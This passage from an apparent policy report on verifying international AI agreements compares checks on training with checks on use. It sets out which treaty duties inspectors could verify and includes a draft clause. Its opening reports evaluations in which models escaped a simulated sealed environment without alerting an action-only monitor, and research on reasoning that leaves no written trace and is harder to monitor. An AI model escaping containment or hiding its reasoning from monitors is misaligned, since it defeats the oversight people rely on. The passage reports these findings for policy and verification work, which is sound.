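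*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports results from AISI's tests. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sealed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

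The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pre-training to more reasoning without written steps, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Verification depends on whether the bad intention is the user's or the model's. A person who asks for help with a weapon still has to type the request and read the answer, and both appear in the log. An agent that pursues something its user never asked for may leave no evidence except its actions. For agents, inspectors should rely on records of the systems the agent entered and treat its written reasoning as supplementary evidence.

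### Why use is harder to verify than training

A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, and outsiders can find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable, chiefly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Large sites may still escape notice if someone deliberately hides them.

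Models can be used at a far smaller scale. Sixteen H100s can run a leading open-weight model, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner, enough for about 60,000 such clusters. Many of those chips are surely doing ordinary work, but inspectors would have no list of sites to visit.

Verifying what a model is used for is also harder than verifying its training. Inspectors of training mostly need to know how much computation went into a model, but inspectors of use may need to judge the purpose of a request, which the request itself may not reveal. Scher and Thiergart observe that many goals require all inference of a deployed model to be known and monitored. They suggest keeping the parameters inside a few very secure data centres and watching those closely, which would again make verification a matter of monitoring sites. This is not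 possible for a model whose parameters are already public.

### Which duties could be verified

| Duty | Who could check it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No very large post-training run at a declared site | Foreign inspectors, now | They can count chips, visit, read meters and ask for code |
| Tests of published models | Anyone, now | The parameters are public |
| Only approved, unmodified models at a declared site | Foreign inspectors, after more development | Exact reruns exist, but the shared computer and complete traffic records do not |
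| Customer checks, access limits and bans on a commercial service | Home authorities | They can read logs and punish companies |
| Incident reports, and limits on agents | Home authorities, with some help from victims | Victims sometimes have records of their own |
| Removal of safeguards by a known company | Home authorities | Small changes leave little physical trace |
| Small fine-tunes, scaffolds and use on private machines | Nobody, reliably | No provider, log or visible site |
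| A state's own secret use of a model | Nobody, reliably | The state controls the machines and the evidence |

"Now" in the table applies only if the state lets inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, and the sensors in the 2026 studies are prototypes. For the first row, inspectors would rely mainly on visits and chip counts, supported by power readings.

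When states enforce the rules at home, other members can still check whether a state has passed the required laws, how often its authority has used its powers, and whether it answers requests for records, but not whether it quietly excuses a favoured company. That gap may be tolerable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where a state has its own reasons to enforce the rules. Home enforcement is a poor basis for limits on military use or AI research, because each side would gain from breaking them. An agreement that depends on such limits also needs controls on chips and large sites.

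For approved models, a drafter could write the duty now and delay its start:

> Each party must allow inspectors to rerun a random sample of the inference at its declared sites, beginning six months after the Technical Body certifies a shared facility and a method for recording all traffic. Until then, each party must keep the records that a rerun would require.

The records would be a small burden, because Cankaya found only one item that changes during operation, the number of requests processed together. Operators would still have to keep the inputs and outputs, so the clause would need a limit on how long they are kept and a rule on who may open them.
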